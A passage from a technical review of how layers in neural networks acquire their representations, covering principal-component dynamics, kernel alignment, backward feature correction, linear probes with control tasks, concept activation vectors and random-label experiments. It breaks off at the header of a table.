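*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) shows that this is a realistic concern. Chen and Bonner trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and computed the principal components of the finished networks' activations. They then projected the activations from every earlier epoch (one pass through the data) onto those components. The components with the most variance were almost complete after one epoch, while those with less variance developed gradually, some until the last epochs. Individual units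 did not divide into early and late in this way.

Their result is about components, not layers. But if layers differ in how many low-variance directions they have, averaging over directions could make one layer seem to learn later than another, even when components of equal variance develop at the same time in both. A fair comparison would match components by strength before comparing layers, as in the solvable models.

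Neither study measures whether a layer's features are related to the labels. Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, did this in 2022 using kernels. A layer's kernel is a table of the inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of images. The label kernel is a similar table with 1 for two images of the same class and 0 for two images of different classes. After centring both tables, their alignment is

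alignment = tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁K₁) × tr(K₂K₂)),

where K₁ and K₂ are the centred kernels and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The alignment is 1 if one kernel is a multiple of the other.

Canatar and Pehlevan trained residual networks with 11 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 48 combinations of settings. They analysed the 36 networks that classified more than 95% of the training images correctly. At the end of training, alignment with the labels was lowest in the first layer and highest in the last, and alignment with the input images showed the opposite pattern. Both patterns held across networks whose test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%.

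That is an order in depth, like the falling probe errors that Alain and Bengio found in ResNet-50. Canatar and Pehlevan show changes over time only for the last two layers of three of the networks, at epochs 0, 25 and 5,000. In the network with the worst test accuracy, the last layer's leading directions came to match the training labels, while the layer before it barely improved. A top layer can therefore fit the training labels even when the layer below barely improves, although this network generalised badly.

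Alignment can rise without a layer finding a new direction. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated features, all with variance 1, and one of them matches a two-class label exactly. The alignment is 1/√100, or 0.1. If training shrinks the variance of the other 99 features to 0.01, the alignment rises to 0.995. A linear probe could have predicted the label perfectly before and after this change, so the deeper layers' higher alignment may come partly from reducing irrelevant variation.

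### Upper layers that improve lower ones

In a strictly bottom-up account, a lower layer finishes its work and the layers above build on it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that lower layers need the upper ones to get their own features right. They illustrate this with the target function

g + 0.1(g + x₃²)², where g = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

Ideally, the lower part of the network would learn g and the upper part would use it to compute the rest. But if only the lower part trains, it fits the whole target as well as it can with a polynomial of degree 4. The result might be (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, where some x₃² has been mixed into the feature x₁² to approximate a term that the lower part can't represent. When the upper part trains as well, it fits that term and so removes it from the error. Including x₃² in the feature then no longer reduces the error, and the lower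 part returns to g.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for networks with quadratic activations and connections that skip layers. If the first few layers train together until their prediction error is ε, the squared error in a lower layer's features is at most about

(a² + ε²) / b²,

where b is that layer's contribution to the output and a is the contribution of the next layer, which hasn't trained yet. Suppose three successive layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training only the lowest leaves a squared error of around 0.01 in its features. Once the middle layer has trained too, this falls to around 0.0001. (Both figures ignore constants and assume that ε is about as small as a.)

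The proof requires each layer to contribute much less than the one before it. CIFAR-10 seems to roughly meet this condition, since a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly and going from depth seven to eight adds less than one percentage point to accuracy.

The effect also appears in ordinary networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, for 80 epochs, until its filters stopped improving. They then trained all the layers together, and the first layer's filters visibly improved again.

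They measured the cost of skipping this correction on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. In one of their experiments, they first trained only the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network, which reached 67.3% accuracy. They then froze some of those layers and trained the rest of the network:

| Layers frozen | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
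| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine layers lowered performance by 9.5 percentage points, while freezing only the first did not lower it. Either the first layer's filters were good enough without being adjusted to suit the layers above, or the later layers could compensate for their flaws. The layers after the first did need to change once the upper layers began to train.

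The correction changed the weights only slightly. In the nine-layer case, the average inner product between a unit's weights before and after, with both scaled to unit length, was 0.965. Squaring this gives an overlap of 0.93, so an overlap curve would show these layers as almost finished learning at a point where freezing them lowers accuracy by 9.5 points. The layers had learned most of their directions early, but the small remaining rotation still affected the network's output.

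This is compatible with the experiment by Raghu and colleagues, in which freezing layers from the bottom up succeeded. Their upper layers trained from the beginning, so the lower layers had already received corrections by the time they were frozen, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's lower layers had trained without any upper layers to correct them.

Backward correction could also affect the order in which layers emerge as the training set grows. If the upper layers need 10,000 images to learn anything useful, the lower layers may be roughly right at 1,000 images but reach their final form only at 10,000. The lower layers would then emerge first if the threshold were an overlap of 0.9, but all layers might appear to emerge together if it were 0.99. The original version of Neural LoFi can't reproduce this because it leaves out feedback from later layers.

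### When training steps can stand in for images

If every training step uses new images, the number of images used is the number of steps times the batch size. With batches of 500, a direction that appears at step 20 needed at most 10,000 images. It may have needed fewer, because a lower learning rate would delay the direction without making the data less informative.

During the first epoch, the network sees no image twice. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so Chen and Bonner's result implies that the highest-variance components need at most about that many. The slower components developed over repeated passes, so they might have needed more images than ImageNet has, or only more training time.

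Training repeatedly on the same images does not reduce sampling error. With 1,000 images, the error is about 0.03r, where r is the typical size of a squared feature, whether the network sees them once or a thousand times. A million new images would reduce it to 0.001r. A direction with a true correlation of 0.01r would be clearly detectable with the million images but not with the thousand.

Even on a large fixed dataset, the order in which directions appear during training can differ from the order of their sample sizes. In the simplified dynamics behind Neural LoFi, a direction grows at a rate proportional to its correlation with the label, ρ, while its emergence threshold is (r/ρ)²D, where D is the effective dimension. The following layers are invented examples:

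| Layer | ρ | r | D | Relative growth rate | Emergence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 500 images |
| B, with more competing directions | 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 5,000 images |
| C, like A with all activations doubled | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 500 images |

On 50,000 images, the directions in A and B would grow at the same speed, although B's needs ten times as many images as A's. C's direction would grow four times as fast as A's, although both need the same number. Lower layers can therefore converge first during training whether they need fewer images than higher layers, the same number, or more.

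Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024), in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, varied training time and the number of training images. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and counted how many features of its last hidden layer it used to produce its output. With 1,000 images, it used more than ten. With 5,000, it was in what they call the minimal feature regime, in which about ten features, as many as there are classes, account for nearly all of the output. Around the same training-set size, the test error began to fall faster as they added images.

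The network trained on the full training set reached the minimal regime within five epochs, after processing 250,000 images, counting repeats. The network trained on 1,000 images processed 200,000 over 200 epochs and didn't reach it. Since the totals are similar, the number of distinct images probably explains the different outcomes. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it stayed at its starting value for the first five epochs but fell several times over 200.

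The comparison between 1,000 and 5,000 images is less clear because both networks trained for 200 epochs, so the one with 5,000 images also processed five times as many images in total over training. Nam and colleagues also found that networks can reach the minimal regime on random data, so reaching it doesn't show that the ten features are the right ones.

Keeping the number of steps constant, as Dandi and colleagues did in their test-error comparison, means that networks trained on fewer images see each image more often. With their batches of 512, a thousand steps amount to about ten passes through 50,000 images but 512 passes through 1,000. They also made the learning rate proportional to 1/√n, so it was about seven times higher for 1,000 images than for 50,000. Researchers can hold either the steps or the passes constant, but not both, so a convincing result should hold either way.

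Reusing images can help in a different way, because the network's errors change from one pass to the next. Dandi and colleagues point to theoretical work in which repeated passes let gradient descent avoid limits that apply when it sees each example only once. A network trained for many epochs might therefore find some directions with fewer images than calculated for a single pass.

### Early and late layers with very little data

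Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, compared layers at very different amounts of data. They replaced the whole training set with an equal number of images made by cropping, enlarging, rotating and recolouring a single picture. This removed almost all of the training set's variety.

The networks trained without labels. With one method, RotNet, the network learns to predict how far an image has been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Asano and colleagues then froze the network and fitted a linear probe to each convolutional layer, using ImageNet's labels. The accuracies were:

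| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| RotNet, one picture | 19.9% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 21.9% |
| RotNet, 1.28 million pictures | 18.8% | 31.7% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| With labels, 1.28 million pictures | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

In layer 1, training RotNet on one picture gave all of the improvement over random weights that the full dataset gave. The share was about 90% in layer 2, 63% in layer 3, 52% in layer 4 and 35% in layer 5, so the later layers benefited more from a greater variety of images.

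Asano and colleagues conclude that one picture is enough to train the first few layers as well as millions of labelled pictures would. On ImageNet, this was true only of the first layer. The second was about six points behind the network trained with labels. On CIFAR-10, where they used a different method, BiGAN, training on one picture gave slightly better results than training with labels in the first two layers, but was 12 points behind in the fourth.

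The single photograph in the table is not equivalent to one sample in the emergence thresholds, though, because it measured 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, the area of 4,800 CIFAR-10 images. A first-layer filter covers only a small patch, so the photograph gives it a huge number of examples. Later layers respond to larger regions, of which the photograph contains far fewer. This may partly explain the difference between layers.

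The alterations were also essential. On CIFAR-10, the second layer's probe accuracy was 72.3% with all of them and 56.2% without any, barely better than the 55.5% with random weights. Rescaling alone gave 69.3%. Much of what the early layers learned must have come from seeing the same texture at different sizes and positions.

Training on more pictures didn't always help. With BiGAN on ImageNet, the second layer reached 30.9% with one picture, 16.5% with ten and 17.7% with 1,000. Asano and colleagues chose pictures with rich texture for the single-picture runs but drew the sets of ten and 1,000 at random from the training set. This difference may explain part of the drop, but we still can't determine a threshold for each layer from these results.

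The pretraining used no labels, so the study also can't show when label-related directions emerge. Its result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that freezing the first layer early did no harm. Both results suggest that good first-layer filters depend little on the task, as one would expect if their shapes come mostly from the statistics of small patches.

None of these studies compares the layers of a convolutional network trained with labels on subsets of increasing size. Nam and colleagues varied the number of images but concentrated on the last hidden layer. Dandi and colleagues trained convolutional networks at many sizes but reported only their test errors, and compared individual layers only in the fully connected network.

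Such a comparison would need a control for random starts, which Neural LoFi doesn't need. With its random weights fixed, Neural LoFi gives essentially the same features every time it runs on the same images, but two trained networks with different random starts can learn different features from identical images. One could train pairs of networks on the same subset and other pairs on separate subsets of equal size, then compute a subspace overlap for each layer on held-out images. If the overlap were 0.7 for pairs with the same images and 0.3 for pairs with different ones, the layer's features would still depend heavily on the sample. If the values were 0.7 and 0.68, changing the images would add little to the difference caused by the random starts.

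Repeating this with 100, 300, 1,000 and more images would show how many images it takes to close the gap in each layer. Training additional networks one layer at a time would show how much the result depends on feedback from the upper layers.

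## Linear probes and concept vectors read from each layer

Researchers fit a linear probe to find out whether a layer's activations contain a concept that people can name, such as wheels, fur or sky. Comparing the directions that networks learn from different training sets shows whether those directions recur, but not whether they relate to such concepts.

### Training a probe

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing done to the probe can change it.
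2. Collect images with and without the concept, for example 1,000 photographs that show wheels and 1,000 that don't, and record the layer's activation vector h for each.
3. Find weights w and a bias b that make w·h + b positive for images with wheels and negative for the others. The usual method, logistic regression, converts this number into a probability and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
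4. Measure the probe's accuracy on images it did not train on.

Alain and Bengio point out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

A probe's accuracy measures how well a flat boundary separates the two groups of activation vectors, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it can lose but not add information about the image. If accuracy rises with depth, the layers have rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A layer may still encode the concept in a nonlinear form when a probe fails.

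A probe needs a named concept and images labelled with it. An eigenvector overlap needs neither, because it compares two directions whatever they represent. (Neural LoFi uses the task's labels to compute its directions, but nobody has to say what they mean.)

The two measures can disagree even in the four-image example from the first section. The label-weighted eigenvectors are channels A and B, and the square of channel A separates vehicles from animals perfectly, but no linear probe can classify all four images. The vehicles are at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), so w·h takes opposite values for them, and both can score above zero only if b is positive. The animals are at (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so both can score below zero only if b is negative. If the next layer has one ReLU filter that receives A and another that receives −A, their sum is 3 for vehicles and 1 for animals, and a linear probe works.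 A stable, task-relevant direction can therefore appear one layer before a linear probe can decode the concept.

Conversely, when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual eigenvectors rotate from sample to sample, but a probe can use any direction in the plane they span.

### Untrained layers as a baseline

The error of Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 probes fell from 94% to 31% with depth, while the number of inputs to the probes grew. Each input was one channel's average over its positions, so a probe had 256 inputs after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Extra inputs can make a probe more accurate, but they explain little of this drop, because 53 of the 63 percentage points came between blocks with the same number of channels. Across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, for example, the error fell from 77% to 51%.

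They also probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it, when all its weights were random. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a ReLU produce many different nonlinear functions of the image, which a linear classifier can combine. A probe accuracy of 98% on these digits is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything.

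What counts is the difference that training makes:

gain = accuracy on the trained network − accuracy on an untrained copy.

Both probes have to use the same layer, images and settings, and the untrained accuracy should be averaged over several random starts. Each layer also needs its own baseline. In the ImageNet probes of Asano and colleagues, described in the previous section, accuracy rose by 2.2 points from the fourth layer to the fifth in the network trained with labels but fell by 2.2 points in the untrained network, so the gain from training rose by 4.4 points.

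A strong baseline leaves little room for a gain. On the digits, training could add at most two points, however much it changed the layers. Harder concepts, or fewer images for training the probe, would leave more room. The gain can also be negative, as it was for colour in the networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained to classify shape or texture.

### Probes that can fit any labels

Suppose a layer has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 activations per image, and we train a probe on 2,000 labelled images. Fitting the labels exactly means solving 2,000 equations, one per image, with 32,768 unknown weights. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for any set of labels, even random ones. A probe that uses this solution will be 100% accurate on its training images whether or not the layer represents the concept.

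Accuracy on new images is more informative than accuracy on the training images, since a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will be right about half the time on new images. With 1,000 held-out images, the standard error of that accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. Testing many layers and checkpoints makes it more likely that some probe will score well by chance. Among 400 independent useless probes, the best would typically reach about 55%. Real probes on neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the simplest way to find the chance level is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis.

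Averaging each channel over the 64 positions reduces the inputs to 512. A least-squares probe could then get only about 72% of the coin tosses right on its training images. Alain and Bengio recommend this kind of pooling when a layer is very large. They also use random subsets of the activations. In the Inception v3 network, they kept 1,000 activations at each point they probed, but admit that this favours layers with only 4,000 activations over those with more than 400,000.

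### Control tasks

High accuracy on new images still doesn't show that the layer represents the concept, because the probe may have memorised things that appear in both the training images and the new ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector. They probed it for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences, so a probe can do well on the control by recognising words and memorising their tags.

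They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any assignment of tags. The control also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

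Photographs don't contain repeated words, but a similar control is possible with CIFAR-10's classes. Of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten classes, only one gives the four vehicles. A probe for "vehicle" could be compared with probes for other choices, such as bird, truck, frog and cat. In a network trained on all ten classes, the last layer separates every class from the others, so almost any choice may be decodable and the vehicle probe would not be very selective. The vehicle probe should be much more selective in a network trained only to distinguish animals from vehicles.

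*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, because the representation may already encode what is needed. The paper's own probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

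Another approach is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require probe settings to be chosen carefully.

A comparison between layers needs both an untrained network, to correct for what the architecture provides without training, and a control task, to correct for what the probe could achieve with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang present the two as complementary.

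### Dating a concept by layer and checkpoint

Repeating a probe at every layer and at many points in training shows where and when a concept becomes decodable. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its convolutional network has 20 residual blocks, each of which outputs 256 channels on the 8 by 8 board, or 16,384 activations.

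The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. To limit overfitting, they used a penalty that kept most of the probe's weights at zero. As controls, they fitted probes to the network's input and to random targets. The input is a weaker baseline than an untrained network, which expands the input into many more numbers, but the earliest checkpoints in a map can serve as the stronger baseline.

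Many concepts started to become more decodable at around 32,000 training steps. After 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth block onwards explained more than 75% of the variance in the Stockfish score. A second training run gave similar maps.

Concepts didn't always become easier to decode in deeper layers. In the trained network, some concepts, including threats and the imbalance of pieces, were easiest to decode in early layers and much harder later, so probing only the last layer would have missed them. The later layers had either discarded the information or encoded it nonlinearly.

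Other concepts may rise gradually because a 3 by 3 filter reaches only neighbouring squares, so a network needs several layers to relate a bishop to a queen on the far side of the board. An untrained network has the same limits on how much of the board each layer can draw on, so comparing it with the trained network helps to separate this effect from learning.

The time axis of these maps can't be converted into a number of examples, because the data changes in quality as well as quantity. AlphaZero generates its own games, and they improve as it does. By step 32,000 the network had processed about 131 million positions, counting repeats.

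Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, combined maps of this kind with control tasks. They probed two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints, and used selectivity instead of accuracy. For each concept, they found the interval in which selectivity rises fastest per unit of log time and took the geometric mean of its two ends as the concept's date.

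The training step at which selectivity rises fastest can differ between layers, so averaging it over layers can be misleading. In Pythia-1B, selectivity for how common a word piece is in ordinary text rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average falls between these periods, when few layers were changing quickly.

Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training loss depended on each concept's directions, compared with random directions and the control probe's directions. For 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger, this measure first peaked before selectivity rose fastest. When they instead dated it by when half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only four concepts in each model, so the apparent order depended on the dating method.

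Two equally accurate probes may make different mistakes, so comparing only their accuracy can miss changes in a layer. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared the probes' decisions instead. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs and fitted ten-class probes to its layers at many epochs. To compare two epochs, they counted how often the two probes chose the same class on 1.25 million images, each a weighted mixture of three training photographs.

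With the Adam optimiser, the first layer's decisions moved away from those of the random starting network, then came back towards them late in training, at least for a time. This didn't happen with plain stochastic gradient descent. The layers of ResNet-18 changed at different times, while those of a vision transformer changed together. Most of the artificial images look nothing like photographs, so these measurements describe the classifier's behaviour over pixel space more than on real images. Still, a first layer that seems to have settled can evidently change again, so the time at which it appears to settle depends on the optimiser and on how long training lasts.

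### The same map over sample size

Drawing the map over sample size requires separate networks instead of checkpoints, each trained from scratch on a different number of images, such as 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or more. Every probe must be trained on the same number of labelled images, regardless of how many its network was trained on. If the probe for a network trained on 300 images also had only 300 labelled images, low accuracy could mean either that the network hadn't learned the concept or that the probe had too few examples. None of the networks should have trained on the probe's images.

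Each cell of the map would contain the gain over an untrained network, averaged over several training subsets and random starts. The dating rule used by Wang and colleagues applies without changes. Suppose a layer's gain is 2 points at 300 images, 3 at 1,000, 12 at 3,000 and 14 at 10,000. The fastest rise is between 1,000 and 3,000, so the date is √(1,000 × 3,000), or about 1,700 images. With sample sizes this far apart, the map couldn't distinguish a layer whose gain rises at 1,200 images from one whose gain rises at 2,500.

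The closest precedent is *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images, and probed them for two concepts: snakes, and boundaries between finely patterned and smooth regions. Probe accuracy for snakes rose with depth, while accuracy for the boundaries peaked in the middle of the network. The researchers then estimated which training images had contributed most to each concept, removed up to 10,000 of them and retrained the networks. Probe accuracy in the layer they tested didn't change.

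Konz and colleagues conclude that learning these concepts doesn't depend on a few special images. But they removed only about 8% of the data, so the network could easily still have learned a concept that needs 5,000 or even 50,000 images. Small changes would also have been hard to detect, because the test set for boundaries had 20 images and each one changed the accuracy by five percentage points.

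### Concept activation vectors

A probe gives a direction as well as an accuracy. Its weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between images with and without the concept, and scaling w to unit length gives the concept activation vector (CAV). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs to study a trained network with concepts that nobody had specified during training. CAVs require only a set of example images.

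A CAV is useful only if it represents the intended concept, but high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that it does. For example, a probe for vehicles in CIFAR-10 could rely largely on blue backgrounds.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how common this problem is. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, each using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. The layer has far more activations than each probe had training images, and all 148 probes fitted their training images perfectly.

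They then trained probes without any images of the object. For horses, they collected 50 images without a horse that the first probe had misclassified as horse images. They trained a second probe to distinguish these from ordinary images without horses, then tested it on actual horse images. Averaged over all the concepts, such probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, so they achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' accuracy above chance.

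The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62. A pair with that similarity has an overlap of 0.38, using the squared cosine similarity as for eigenvectors. By comparison, the vectors for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44, or an overlap of 0.19.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose better measures of how well a CAV matches its concept. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random one. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. They compared several ways to obtain a CAV, and "pooled" here means that each channel has the same weight at every position:

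| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary probe, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| Trained to match outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |
| Average of probe and outline vectors, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.21 |

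Chance is 50% in both accuracy columns, so replacing the background removed most of the ordinary probes' above-chance accuracy. Some of the loss may occur because pasted objects look unnatural, which could disturb the network's activations even if the probe ignored the background. Testing the network's own accuracy on the same pasted images would show how large this effect is. The segmentation scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the objects cover. A score of 0.16 would be no better than chance if the average object filled 16% of the image.

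Another measure, robustness, is how little the feature changes when an image is flipped, turned grey or made noisy. Nearly all the methods scored above 0.96, but in a layer with 100,000 activations, even a useless random vector would score about 0.997 because it is almost perpendicular to any given change.

Pooling improved almost every method and takes almost no extra computation. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a probe with separate weights for each position has to learn the same pattern many times. Pooling also makes a CAV easier to compare with the directions from Neural LoFi, because both are then lists of channel weights.

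More concept images also helped, except with the vectors made by subtracting averages. Those vectors were already accurate with few examples, but exceptions have little effect on them. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the average includes grass, and the one photograph of a horse on a beach barely changes it. Training an ordinary probe can shift its boundary to classify that photograph correctly.

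Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether small steps along a "dog" vector raised the network's scores for dog breeds more than for other classes. The steps did so in most layers, but in several late layers the difference largely disappeared. Since probes usually become more accurate with depth, the researchers attribute this to vectors that match the concept poorly. This is the most worrying result for comparisons between layers, because a layer could appear to learn a concept well when its probe is detecting an easy substitute for it.

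### How concept directions form during training

A vector that represents "vehicle" should point the same way whatever the background. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive how this consistency develops during training. Their two binary concepts are shape and colour, but vehicles and animals on blue and green backgrounds can serve as an example here.

The average activation vector of each of the four groups can be written as

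m + sS + cC + scI,

where s is +1 for vehicles and −1 for animals, and c is +1 for blue and −1 for green. The vectors S and C are the separate effects of object and background, and I is their interaction. On blue backgrounds, the difference between vehicles and animals is 2(S + I), and on green ones it is 2(S − I). If S and I are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

α = (1 − v) / (1 + v), where v = |I|² / |S|².

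Yang and colleagues call α the abstraction of the concept. It is 1 when the background does not affect the direction, and 0.6 when the squared length of the interaction is a quarter that of S.

Abstraction determines how well a probe works in a context it hasn't seen. Suppose we train a probe only on blue backgrounds, and the two groups' averages on green backgrounds are four standard deviations apart. The probe's error on green backgrounds would be about 2% for α = 1, 12% for α = 0.6 and 50% for α = 0.

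They obtain an exact solution for a linear network with one hidden layer, assuming that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden layer. Each component of the representation then has a strength λ that grows at the rate

2γ λ λₓ λᵧ / (1 + γλ)²,

where λₓ and λᵧ are the component's strengths in the inputs and targets, and γ sets how freely the readout can use large weights. While λ is small, it grows exponentially, much as the directions with large eigenvalues do in the theory behind Neural LoFi. If S is stronger than I in the data, S grows first and α rises. The denominator then slows S down while I catches up, so α falls again to a final value of

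(1 − √(vₓvᵧ)) / (1 + √(vₓvᵧ)),

where vₓ and vᵧ are the values of v for the inputs and targets.

The size of the initial weights has no effect on this final value, but it determines how high α gets on the way. Take vₓ = vᵧ = ½, and let S and I start out equally strong in the hidden layer. The exact solution gives:

| Initial strength (γλ) | Highest α during training | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
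| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.33 |

Smaller initial weights give S more time to pull ahead before it slows down. The time α spends near its peak also grows, in proportion to the logarithm of 1 over the initial strength. With very small weights, training may stop before the decline begins, making the direction look permanently consistent. In small residual networks trained on images of coloured shapes, Yang and colleagues likewise found that larger initial weights lowered the highest abstraction reached.

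For deeper linear networks, they assume that all layers grow in step. Let αₓ and αᵧ be the abstraction of the inputs and targets. With L hidden layers, the last one ends with

arctanh α = (arctanh αₓ + L arctanh αᵧ) / (L + 1).

If αₓ is 0.1 and αᵧ is 0.9, the value at the last hidden layer is 0.66 with one hidden layer, 0.81 with three and 0.87 with eight. Within the network with three hidden layers, the values are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.81 from first to last. Among the residual networks, too, abstraction was higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

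The spacing between layers follows the same arctanh rule throughout training. As the last layer's abstraction rises from the input's 0.1, that layer passes 0.4 first, followed by the second layer and then the first. Dating the concept by that threshold would therefore suggest that the network learns from the top down, although the weights in all its layers grow together. The theory treats the dataset as fixed, and the experiments used 1,000 images for each combination of shape and colour throughout, so these dates are measured in training time.

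Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide layers, applying a ReLU never increases the size of α and usually reduces it. In DINOv3, an image transformer, skipping the nonlinearity just before the measurement raised or preserved the abstraction of shape in every layer. Yang and colleagues also find that ReLU networks depend more on input structure and less on labels than linear networks do. With perfectly clean labels, a linear network always ends at α = 1, but their ReLU model does so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the concept. Researchers comparing concept vectors across layers should therefore take them all before the ReLU or all after it.

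## Random-label and intervention experiments

A direction can be stable, easy to decode and large, yet unrelated to the labels or the network's answer. Researchers can produce such cases, for example by training a network on meaningless labels or by removing a concept to see whether the output changes.

### Networks trained on random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. For one network, they computed the covariance matrix of the 256 first-layer filters, which had 27 weights each, and compared its eigenvectors with those of the image patches' covariance matrix.

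The misalignment score is zero when the patch eigenvectors are also eigenvectors of the filters' covariance matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) from the first section scores 0 against its own eigenvectors and 0.5 against the two channels. Over 40 epochs of training, with either random or real labels, the score stayed much lower for the patch eigenvectors than for a random set of perpendicular directions.

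Symmetry explains this result. Suppose the patches come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Reversing the sign of every patch's component along one eigenvector leaves this distribution unchanged. The same reversal leaves the distribution of the initial weights unchanged, because they have no preferred direction. The first layer uses weights and patches only through their inner products, which stay the same if both are reversed. Gradient descent on reversed patches, starting from reversed weights, therefore ends with reversed weights. Because random labels have no connection to the patches, the original and reversed training runs are equally likely.

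Let a and b be a trained filter's components along two different patch eigenvectors. Flipping the sign of b turns ab into −ab. These two values are equally likely, so ab averages to zero. The filters' covariance matrix is therefore diagonal in the basis of patch eigenvectors, so the patch eigenvectors are also its eigenvectors.

This is exact only when averaged over many training runs. Maennel and colleagues say that it also holds for Adam, but Adam rescales each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry unless the eigenvectors line up with individual pixels. Real labels also break the symmetry, since a reversal could turn a typical vehicle patch into a typical animal patch. Maennel and colleagues suggest that the alignment still occurs because such small patches are nearly independent of the label.

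Training changes how much the filters vary along each eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, the filters' variation first rose and then fell as the patches' variation along the eigenvector increased, and the curve had a similar shape for real and random labels.

Directions found without labels can still speed up learning. Maennel and colleagues built the filters of a small convolutional network from the eigenvectors of its inputs, one layer after another, much like Neural LoFi without the labels. They then trained the whole network on real labels:

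| Layers built from eigenvectors | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
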